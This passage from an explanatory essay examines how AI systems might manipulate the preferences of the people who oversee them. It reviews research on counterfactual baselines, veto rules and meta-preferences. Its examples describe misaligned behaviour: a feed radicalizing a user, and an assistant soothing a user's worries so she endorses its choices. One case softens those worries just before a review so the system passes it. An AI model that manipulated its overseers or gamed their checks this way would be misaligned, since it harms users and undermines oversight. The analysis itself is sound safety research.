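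Path-specific objectives include several of the repairs discussed earlier. Farquhar and colleagues describe frozen preferences as the version in which the delicate part stays as it is. Decoupled approval is the version in which the default is a second, independent draw from the system's current policy. These methods differ mainly in the history they substitute for the real one.

### Influence that nobody aimed at

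A system with no incentive to change someone can still change her. Farquhar and colleagues tested their objective on a simulated recommender from earlier work by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who get good recommendations return more often, and all users grow fonder of the topics they see. The researchers treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty, since a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good.

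Path-specific training slowed the drift in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy. It left the growth in loyalty about the same and added less than 15% to the training time. But tastes still drifted, as they did to some extent even when the recommendations were completely random. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it moves their tastes faster, whether or not it is rewarded for doing so.

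Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that it is rarely harmed unless something targets it. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives any amount of fumbling. Political beliefs might be fairly stable, they suggest, because people already live among influences pulling in many directions. But that stability would fail, they say, if the articles a reader finds most interesting, given her present opinions, were the ones that radicalize her. A recommender could then radicalize her just by choosing the articles that interest her most. One example is enough to show that something is unstable, but nobody has a general way to show that it is stable.

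This gives the system's designers only part of what they wanted. A system with no incentive to change Alice won't search for her weak points, and searching for them makes a capable system's influence over her dangerous.

### Which history is the neutral one?

All these methods compare the real world with one in which the system did something else, and someone has to specify what. Even a world in which the assistant was never switched on is not a neutral baseline, because other things would have influenced Alice there. She might have spent her evenings on the delivery app, with its promotions for burgers, and the assistant would then be serving preferences that another company's software had shaped. And if she had been looking forward to having an assistant, in that world she might mostly want to know how to get it repaired.

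A news feed has to show something, so it has no "off" setting. Farquhar and colleagues used random articles as the default policy for their recommender, but those articles also changed users' tastes.

A default that isn't neutral still removes the incentive, as long as the system can't control it. Farquhar and colleagues require that the substituted history not depend on the system's present action, even indirectly, and the delivery-app version of Alice meets that requirement as well as any other. Choosing a default therefore means choosing which Alice to serve. It is better for people to argue about that openly and in advance than to leave the choice to a system that benefits from the answer.

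The choice of default matters because it determines what counts as success, as it did for the child and its parents. A company could choose "our usual promotions" as the default for its new assistant. It could then truthfully say that the assistant has no incentive to move customers away from what they would have wanted, even though the company's promotions had already determined what that was. Farquhar and colleagues recommend taking the default from a policy that people have reason to trust. Where no such policy is available, Carroll and colleagues think developers should be more cautious about influence in general.

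### Estimating a year that didn't happen

Developers can't observe what Alice would have wanted without an assistant, so they have to predict it. One way is for a company to withhold its assistant from a random group of customers and see how their preferences develop. The natural shifts objective needs only probabilities, so such a group could provide much of the information it requires. This works less well once a system is so common that the people without it live among people who use it.

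Developers can also learn a model of how people change. Carroll and colleagues trained a model to predict, before a recommender was deployed, how it would shift its users' preferences. When they penalized recommenders for moving users away from "safe shifts", the recommenders stayed much closer to those shifts than unpenalized ones did. Scores based on the model's estimates correlated strongly with the true scores and ranked the systems in the same order.

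The researchers could check this because they had built the users. With real people, there is no true score to compare against. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model which predicts behavior well would deserve some confidence. That seems right for predictions like what someone will click on next week, but a model could predict every click and still be wrong about what the person cares about.

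Errors also add up, so the longer the assistant works for Alice, the less likely it is to be acting on what she would have wanted without its influence. Suppose a model has a 5% chance each month of missing a change in what the hypothetical Alice wants, and that one miss leaves it wrong from then on. After a year, it has a 54% chance of still being right about her. After two years, it has a 29% chance.

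Developers can have the system restart its estimate from the real Alice at each decision, predicting how she would develop from that point without further interference. Farquhar and colleagues define their default histories this way, so the forecast has to reach only as far as the system plans ahead. But the new starting point includes everything the system has already done to her. An agent with this kind of baseline takes the short path once somebody is in the river. Each small, unintended change becomes part of the baseline for the next one, and after two years the "uninfluenced" Alice may be someone the assistant largely made. A fixed starting date avoids this, but then the forecast has to cover the whole two years. A date in between shortens the forecast but still includes some of the system's influence in the baseline.

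Path-specific objectives are also hard to calculate. Suppose the assistant fills Alice's fridge with salad. The full fridge affects what she eats tonight and, over time, her tastes. The objective counts only the first effect. To calculate it, the designers need to know what Alice would eat from a full fridge if her tastes had developed as they would with an empty one. No experiment can put her in that position, so, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, experiments can't determine path-specific effects beyond a single step. Designers can calculate them in a simulation, where they control both the world with the full fridge and the world with the empty one, or by making further assumptions about how the two worlds relate. Even a poor estimate removes the incentive to influence her tastes, provided the system can't affect the estimate, though it may make the system less useful.

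### Lessons she could learn only from the system

The natural shifts objective can exclude a person's complaint because the system's own mistake prompted it. Derek learns that he hates being a poet only because his assistant made him one. Without the assistant's influence, he would still dream of being a poet, so the objective favors keeping him one, just as frozen preferences do. It also leaves out the news reader's disappointment, because a reader who never saw any clickbait would still trust the site.

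One drawback of counterfactual reward functions, which Everitt and colleagues recognize, is that the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the safe policy. This matters because many corrections are reactions to something the user didn't foresee. If the assistant reorganizes Alice's kitchen and she tells it never to do that again, it may ignore her because she might not have given that instruction if it had left the kitchen alone.

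Designers can reduce the problem by choosing a default policy that does more than stay silent. The safe policy in the grid world goes to the user and waits for her instructions. The assistant's default could be to describe its plans to Alice and ask what she thinks, without carrying any of them out. Its target would then include her view of having her kitchen reorganized. This would help with anything she can judge from a description. It wouldn't help Derek much, since he had presumably heard that poets can be unhappy. How the assistant describes its plans can also influence Alice, so the designers would have to write those descriptions very carefully.

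One could also count the real Alice's complaints about things the system did and ignore her praise. That would have saved Derek. But an assistant that acts on her complaints and ignores her thanks will soon learn that it is safest to do very little. A manipulated person can also complain about the wrong things, as influenced Bob does when nobody shows him conspiracy theories.

### When being left alone is bad for her

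A person's development without the system may not be good for them. Suppose Bob would have become a conspiracy theorist on his own within the year. From that point on, the natural shifts objective scores the system by the preferences he would have had as a conspiracy theorist. The system shows him what he would have wanted and won't try to talk him out of those beliefs first. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that using natural development as the standard means giving up on improving on it, which is a serious limitation for a system acting as a therapist or a teacher.

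One can defend this restraint. We don't usually blame a librarian for handing over the book a reader asks for. A system that tries to improve people needs a standard of improvement, and a wrong standard applied to millions of users could do far more harm than letting people make their own mistakes. This defense is strongest for a news feed or a shopping assistant. It is weaker for a therapy system, because someone who signs up for therapy has already said that she doesn't want to go on developing as she would have without it.

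The strict constraint causes problems much sooner, because it forbids any departure from natural development. The cognitive state θ includes beliefs, so an assistant that tells Alice her train is late has already changed θ. A system that mostly talks could do almost nothing except stay silent. Developers could loosen the rule by leaving ordinary factual beliefs out of θ, or they could penalize departures instead of banning them, as Carroll and colleagues did with their recommenders. A penalty would let the assistant mention the train, but it would also let it manipulate Alice whenever the gain outweighs the penalty, so a lot depends on how the developers set it.

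Carroll and colleagues propose another way to allow some influence without deciding in general which kinds are good. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every cognitive state the person could reach would score it at least as high as doing nothing:

E_π[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] ≥ E_{π_noop}[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})] for every θ

The system then picks a policy from this set such that no other policy in the set does better for one θ without doing worse for another. Under this rule, the system may change Alice if worried Alice, unworried Alice and every other version of Alice it could bring about agree that the change leaves her no worse off.

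In the five examples, this rule allows influence only for the man who drinks too little water. Diana still gets no nudges, because when she is tired she would rather be left on the couch, and the rule lets her tired self veto them. Bob is protected for the same reason, since Bob as he would be without the system's influence can veto the conspiracy theories. The rule has to treat these two cases alike because they have the same scores and transitions. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if doing nothing is the only policy that passes, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

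## What would count as an overseer's unmanipulated preferences?

Most of the repairs so far rely on the judgment of a particular version of Alice, such as Alice in May or the Alice who never met the assistant, but they don't specify what would make that version's preferences unmanipulated. People form many of their preferences while others are questioning, informing or teaching them, so no adult would meet the simplest standard, which is that nobody has influenced their preferences.

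### Preferences that form in the asking

*Constructive Alignment* reviews decades of research on how people form preferences. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people favor a medical treatment more when they hear the odds of surviving it than when they hear the odds of dying, even if the two descriptions are equivalent. People's preferences among the same options also depend on whether they choose one, rate them or put a price on each. In surveys, the order of the questions can change the answers.

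Choosing can change a preference too. Psychologists have known since the 1950s that after people pick one of two options, they often come to value it more and the rejected one less. Later studies found that this happens mostly when the original preference was weak or uncertain. An assistant that asks Alice on the first of May whether she prefers salads or burgers may therefore help create the preference it records.

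People still have some preferences before anyone asks. Few would prefer a broken leg to a holiday, however the question was worded. A developer could ask the same question in several ways and rely on the answers only when they agree. That should work for settled preferences, but Alice's answers will disagree most when she is unsure, which is when the assistant most needs to ask her.

Keeping people uninformed wouldn't make their preferences more genuine, because those preferences may rest on false beliefs. Earlier research by the same team found that students' preferences about their education rested partly on false folk theories of learning, and changed when someone corrected those theories.

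### Changes that nobody engineered

A preference can be suspect even when no one has tampered with it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster studied people who stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster called these preferences *adaptive*. They form because wanting less is less frustrating, and the person doesn't notice the change. He contrasted them with the preferences of someone who deliberately trains herself to be content with what she has.

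If fresh food is expensive where Alice lives, she may have stopped wanting it years before she had an assistant. An assistant that serves her present preferences would help keep her satisfied with too little, but one that overrides them would be claiming to know what she wants better than she does. Elster's account suggests asking whether a preference would survive if the missing option became available. This test is useful, but carrying it out requires somebody to make fresh food affordable, which is another influence on Alice.

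L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses choices such as whether to have a first child. Becoming a parent can teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way, and it can also change what she cares about. She doesn't know beforehand what it will be like, and afterwards she judges it by preferences that parenthood gave her. A designer can't consult her when she is both fully informed and unchanged, because there is no such time.

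Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a young Russian who expects to inherit a lot of land and wants to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later changes his mind and asks her to. If he asks in middle age, nobody has manipulated him, but she still has to decide whether she owes more to the young man or the older one.

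One could give every version of the person a say. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), treats someone's past, present and future selves rather like a group making a decision together, and weights the utilities of each. This is fairer than counting only one self, but the result depends heavily on the weights. In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, over ten steps, the best policy is to influence Bob if his natural and influenced selves have equal weight. Natural Bob needs about 65% of the weight to prevent this. If a system can create new selves who approve of it, giving weight to every self rewards the system for creating them.

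### An idealized judge

Another approach is to look for a better version of the overseer instead of an earlier or undisturbed one. Carroll and colleagues call the corresponding objective *privileged reward*:

U_PR = R_{θ*}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ*}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ*}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Here θ* is the cognitive state whose judgments the designer considers correct, which can be one that no real person could reach. The objective works well if the designer picks a good θ*, but doesn't help her pick one. A system that follows the objective can also leave people with attitudes that θ* doesn't include. For example, if θ* is Derek's state when he dreamed of being a poet, the system still makes him a poet who hates poetry.

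Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" (1952) is one candidate for θ*. This imaginary judge knows and can vividly imagine all the relevant facts, and is impartial and calm. Firth chose these traits by thinking about what makes someone a good judge of moral questions. Nobody could manipulate the observer with an argument, because someone who already knows everything has nothing to learn and can't be deceived.

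But an impartial observer would care about Alice's dinner only as a moral question. To find out what Alice wants, we would have to imagine Alice herself with all that knowledge. If Paul is right, some of that knowledge can come only from experiences that would change her. A fully informed Alice would have to know what it is like to be a parent, a monk and a soldier, and it isn't clear that she would still care about the same things as the actual Alice.

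Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposes that a system act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The system would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agree. Yudkowsky also wanted people's wishes to guide how the extrapolation is done, but programmers would have to choose a starting procedure before those wishes could count.

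The people in this extrapolation learn things and talk to one another, so they can meet persuasive arguments. Suppose Alice would hear a moving case for enjoying life while it lasts, and an equally moving account from a man who ignored his doctor. If hearing either one first would make her dismiss the other, two equally well-informed Alices could end up with different values. Yudkowsky's proposal partly addresses this by tracking "spread", meaning how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, and "distance", meaning how hard it would be for the present person to understand it. A system that found a large spread could decline to act. However, a small spread doesn't rule out manipulation, because a good enough trick would persuade Alice whenever she heard it.

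Christiano's 2012 formalization of "indirect normativity" makes the hypothetical process much more definite. It describes a particular person deliberating in a simulated environment with enormous computing power, and defines the system's utility function as whatever she eventually writes down. The system never has to run the simulation, because it treats the answer as a mathematical fact to estimate, like a distant digit of pi. Nothing it does in the real world can change that fact, so the definition gives it no reason to influence its actual overseer.

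The designers choose the person and her starting environment, and she chooses how to reflect from then on. The remaining danger is that she will come across a misleading argument while reflecting. Suppose one argument in a million is a trick that would convince her regardless of its merits. If she examines a million arguments, there is about a 63% chance that she encounters at least one trick. She could make copies of herself to check each argument, but a trick that works on her would probably work on them too. More reflection gives her more time to correct her mistakes but also exposes her to more tricks.

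The overseer could refuse to hear certain kinds of argument, but to know which kinds to avoid, she would need a way to tell being manipulated from being convinced.

### What makes influence manipulative?

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) find in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that definitions of manipulation depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The same behavior can meet some of these criteria but not others.

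Maya, who is fifteen, likes pop songs and says she never wants to like classical music. Her music teacher wins her over by picking pieces with tunes she will recognize, playing them when she is in a good mood, and praising her when she notices something. A year later she loves string quartets and finds her old favorites dull. The school rewards the teacher when pupils choose to continue with music.

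Sam watches fitness videos on a feed that a company trained to maximize watch time. Slightly angrier videos hold his attention longer, so the feed shows him more of them. Within a year he has extreme political views that would have appalled him before. Nobody at the company wanted this, and Sam is grateful to the feed because he believes it showed him the truth.

| Possible mark of manipulation | Maya's teacher | Sam's feed |
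|---|---|---|
| Incentive: the influencer gains from the change | Yes | Yes |
| Intent: the influencer plans the change | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Covertness: the person is unaware of how the influence works | Partly | Mostly |
| Harm: the person ends up worse off | By her old tastes, yes; by her new ones, no | By his old views, yes; by his new ones, no |

An AI system's incentives don't determine whether an overseer's preferences have been manipulated. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that a system can have an incentive to manipulate people and never act on it, or can manipulate someone by chance without one. They still consider incentives important because they expect training incentives to cause a large share of the manipulation that systems learn.

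Using intent to identify manipulation would get these cases backwards, since the teacher clearly has a plan and the feed may only be ranking the next video. Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand its behavior as part of reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects an objective. They suggest testing whether a system adapts when its influence starts to work differently. If angry videos stopped influencing Sam and the feed found another way to influence him, that would look more like a plan.

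*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) values intent because it distinguishes systems that manipulate people by accident from those that do so systematically. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) notes that a court could also attribute intent to a system by looking at what its designers intended, or at what effects they should have foreseen, as in negligence cases. If the company could have foreseen that its feed would radicalize people, the feed counts as manipulative under the foreseeability standard even if it has no plan. But the teacher also foresaw that Maya would come to love quartets, so the court would still have to decide that radicalization is harmful and a love of quartets isn't.

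Covertness fits common intuitions better. Carroll, Chan and colleagues argue that it is probably necessary for manipulation, because someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully agree to it and coerced if they don't. That leaves out a common kind of case. Suppose a bakery blows the smell of bread into the street, and Alice knows why, resents it and buys a loaf anyway. This isn't coercion by the definition they cite, which requires that she have only one acceptable choice, because she could easily have walked on. It isn't persuasion either, because the bakery hasn't given her a reason to buy bread. If this is manipulation, manipulation doesn't have to be covert.

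Making covertness the test would also make manipulation easy to excuse. The company could display a notice saying that its recommendations may affect users' political opinions, and Sam's year might still go exactly as before. It is also unclear how much he would have to understand for the influence not to count as covert, since even the feed's designers may not know how it holds his attention. Maya knows that her teacher wants her to enjoy the music, but not that he waits for her good moods. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* treats covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation that can sometimes mislead, which seems about right.

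In Sam's case, most people would point to harm. Under one definition that Carroll, Chan and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. Experiments can provide some of the evidence. *Constructive Alignment* cites a randomized study from before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarized and reported greater well-being, but also followed the news less. Someone still has to weigh those effects to decide whether the people were better off overall, and if Sam judges his own case now, he will say that the feed did him good.

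Some researchers avoid this by counting all intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Maya's teacher would then count as manipulative, while the feed might not. This definition would also rule out software that chooses the order of a pupil's mathematics exercises, since such software is useful only if it changes what the pupil believes. Under a definition that requires all four marks, it could be that neither the teacher nor the feed counts as manipulative, because nobody can show that the feed had a plan.

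### One model, two stories

Maya and Sam disagree with their former selves in the same way, so a model that records only their preferences could treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues make this point with the examples of Bob and Diana, which have the same scores and transitions.

Suppose a system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, and a general-purpose assistant is equally likely to meet either of them. Any objective that considers only the scores and transitions must recommend the same thing in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. A designer who knew which case she was dealing with could write a separate rule for each. But a social media feed affects people's hobbies, travel plans and politics all at once, and nobody can write a rule for every such change in advance.

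One can object that the model is incomplete. It omits that the conspiracy theories are false and that Diana has wanted to get fit for years, and if those facts matter, designers should include them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on what the model leaves out, but they doubt that anyone could elicit every relevant fact from people and express it as reward. Anyone who raises this objection also concedes that a system can't judge a change only from the person's preferences before and after it. The system also needs information about how the change happened or what the person thinks of changing in that way.

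### Asking people how they want to change

A *meta-preference* is a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to care less about status or being glad that one can still be talked out of things. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that any account of how AI may change people's preferences needs to include meta-preferences. It also points out that idealized judges already depend on them. When a philosopher defines a person's true interests as what she would want with full information and no time pressure, those conditions reflect a view about which ways of forming preferences are good. On this account, Alice's own meta-preferences should decide how an idealized Alice reflects.

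*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a recommender shouldn't simply avoid changing its users, because people often consent to change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask its users how much time they want to spend on it next month, and take the answer into account. It could also ask them afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed.

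The model that Carroll and colleagues use for Bob and Diana can't state meta-preferences directly. R_θ scores what happens in the world, so a person can object to a change in herself only by objecting to the actions that cause it. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the reward function to score changes from one cognitive state to another. We might write this as

R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, θ_t → θ_{t+1})

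where θ is the state doing the scoring and the arrow is the change it scores. Tired Diana could then give −100 to being nudged and +150 to becoming someone who wants to exercise, while natural Bob could give a large negative score to becoming a conspiracy theorist. This would let a system tell the two stories apart using what each person actually says. If the score can also depend on the action, Alice could accept losing her worries because a doctor had cleared her, and reject losing them because an assistant had soothed her.

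Asking both before and after the change works less well for Maya and Sam. Maya has said that she never wants to like classical music, so her meta-preferences count against her teacher. Sam might sincerely have told his feed that he wanted to hear what the mainstream media won't tell him. The feed did what he asked, and he approves of the result. So the feed does better on this test than the teacher does.

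Sam's first answer may have been too vague to count as consent to a year of propaganda. A platform could ask more specifically whether he wants his politics to change, and which sources he would trust to change them. But these questions can themselves put ideas in his head, and the company that writes them earns money from his attention. Carroll, Chan and colleagues recognize this conflict of interest, and add that respecting some meta-preferences may be unethical.

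Influence can also change meta-preferences, such as Alice's wish not to be manipulated. One could then ask how a person wants her meta-preferences to develop. *Recognising the importance of preference change* describes third-order preferences, such as the desire for one's preferences to be consistent with each other. These may help when lower-order preferences conflict, but a system could influence them too, and few people have well-thought-out preferences at the fourth or fifth level.

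Nora Ammann's *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024) draws on Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which a person works toward a value that she doesn't yet fully grasp. For example, someone might take a music class because she suspects the music has something worth loving, even though she can't hear it yet. On this kind of view, a change in values is more likely to be legitimate if the person takes an active part in it and can still question where it is leading.

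This explains why a good teacher seems different from a feed even if the pupil was reluctant at first. Maya can argue with her teacher, compare what he says with what she hears, and go back to her pop songs. But being active isn't enough, because Sam may have spent his nights "doing his own research". The difference must be whether he could still have found a reason to stop and taken it seriously. A feed that shows him only videos that agree with him makes this less likely. Nobody can reliably tell whether he could still have been persuaded to stop from a record of what he watched, which would look much like an enthusiastic student's.

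### Giving every version of her a veto

Designers who would rather avoid defining unmanipulated preferences could use the rule described earlier, which lets every reachable version of a person veto a policy she would score below doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues call it *ParetoUD* (for Pareto efficiency and unambiguous desirability). Designers using it don't need to specify which influence is manipulative or compare one state's scores with another's. The rule also removes much of the reward for changing the overseer, because worried Alice keeps her veto even after the assistant has soothed her.

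The rule sometimes permits influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. A system can encourage either career or leave Taylor undecided. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career, and the rule allows it to choose between them arbitrarily. A company that sells cooking courses could break every such tie in favor of cooking without violating the rule. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future work could borrow fairer methods from the theory of group decisions.

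More often, somebody objects. Maya at the start of the year would rate the lessons as worse than no lessons, so the teacher has to stop. Sam before his radicalization would veto the angry videos. The rule protects Sam, but it also stops a teacher whom most people would thank.

Under this rule, even versions of a person who will never exist can object. Suppose a persuasive assistant could turn Alice into someone who despises healthy food. That Alice is reachable, so she can veto a salad even if the assistant would never create her. A weaker assistant that couldn't change Alice as much would face fewer vetoes, so the rule tends to become stricter as a system becomes more capable of influencing people. That may be a sensible precaution, but the most capable assistants might be allowed to do almost nothing. *Constructive Alignment* similarly argues that, without further assumptions about which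 changes are good, the rule will usually recommend inaction.

### Limiting how she may change

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI systems will change people and tries to limit how. The system pursues an estimate of the person's well-being over her whole history with it, but it may use only policies that meet certain constraints. The paper calls these constraints meta-preferences, although designers choose them and the person doesn't have to share them.

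The one called *reflective endorsement* requires that she doesn't regret what happened:

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

Here τ is the whole history, θ_T is her preferences at the end (the paper models her beliefs separately), D_refl measures how dissatisfied she is when she looks back, and ε_refl is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. This test has the same weakness as final reward. After months of soothing, Alice endorses the burgers in December, so the assistant passes.

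The flaw is weaker when the overseer's endorsement is a condition to meet rather than a score to raise, because an assistant that already meets the condition gains nothing from making her more approving. But if the most rewarding policy would leave her dissatisfied, the assistant can change her so that she endorses it. The estimate of her well-being doesn't clearly prevent this. The paper means her true well-being, but the assistant has to estimate that from her behavior, feedback and language, all of which it can influence.

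Three of the other constraints offer little protection against this kind of change in values:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's cravings, practical goals, long-term commitments and values. Alice's craving for burgers conflicts with her concern for her health. Soothing the concern away removes the conflict, so this constraint can count in favor of the soothing.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind her preferences don't grow on average. It rules out telling her that fried food is grilled. It doesn't rule out true remarks that slowly teach her to care less.
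- **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the system to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants, including her ability to rethink her preferences. This could help Alice early on. But the paper gives no formula for it, and the pressure to keep her options open falls as the system becomes surer of her. A contented Alice who always orders burgers is easy to be sure about.

The protection therefore depends mostly on *bounded influence*, the pair of caps described earlier. They apply to the system's influence on her at each step *t*, which is

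Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π₀}[θ_t])

Here d measures the distance between her average preferences under the system's policy π and under the baseline policy π₀. The paper describes the first cap, δ_max, as a limit on the shift in a single step. Read literally, though, it limits how far her preferences can be from the baseline at every step, so a hundred small reassurances couldn't add up to a shift larger than δ_max.

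How well this limit protects Alice depends on how firm her preferences are. In the earlier dinner example, she gave a salad 4 points and a burger 9 − 2 × 3 = 3, with a weight of 2 on her health. If the assistant lowers the weight to 1.6, which a δ_max of 0.5 allows, the burger gets 9 − 1.6 × 3 = 4.2 and beats the salad. If her weight had been 4, the assistant would have had to lower it below about 1.67, a much larger change than the limit allows. Bounded influence protects people least when they are close to undecided, and research on choice suggests that their preferences are also the easiest to change.

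The second cap, the budget B for the total over all steps, also has the odd effect of penalizing lasting changes more than brief, well-timed ones. Suppose B is 10. Keeping Alice's weight 0.4 below the baseline for a year adds up to 365 × 0.4 = 146, far over the budget. Lowering it by 0.4 for only the last twenty days adds up to 8. An assistant that had served her burgers all year could therefore soften her worries just before the December review and pass both tests. Checking her endorsement at several times, which the paper mentions as an alternative, would make this harder. The budget would also count a lasting love of music against Maya's teacher every day.

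Comparing averages can also miss large changes. Suppose a feed is equally likely to push Sam to the far left or the far right. His average position stays the same, so Δ(t) can be zero even though he is certain to become an extremist. Designers could fix this by comparing the whole range of likely outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do in their test for influence.

The baseline also affects the verdict on each case. For education, the paper suggests comparing a system with a human tutor. If Maya had learned from an AI tutor, this comparison would excuse most of the change in her taste, because a good human teacher would have changed it too. A company could likewise try to excuse Sam's feed by comparing it with the feed he used before. *Constructive Alignment* notes that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate when a person's existing path involves addiction or violence. The designers then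 have to decide for themselves which changes in that person would be improvements.
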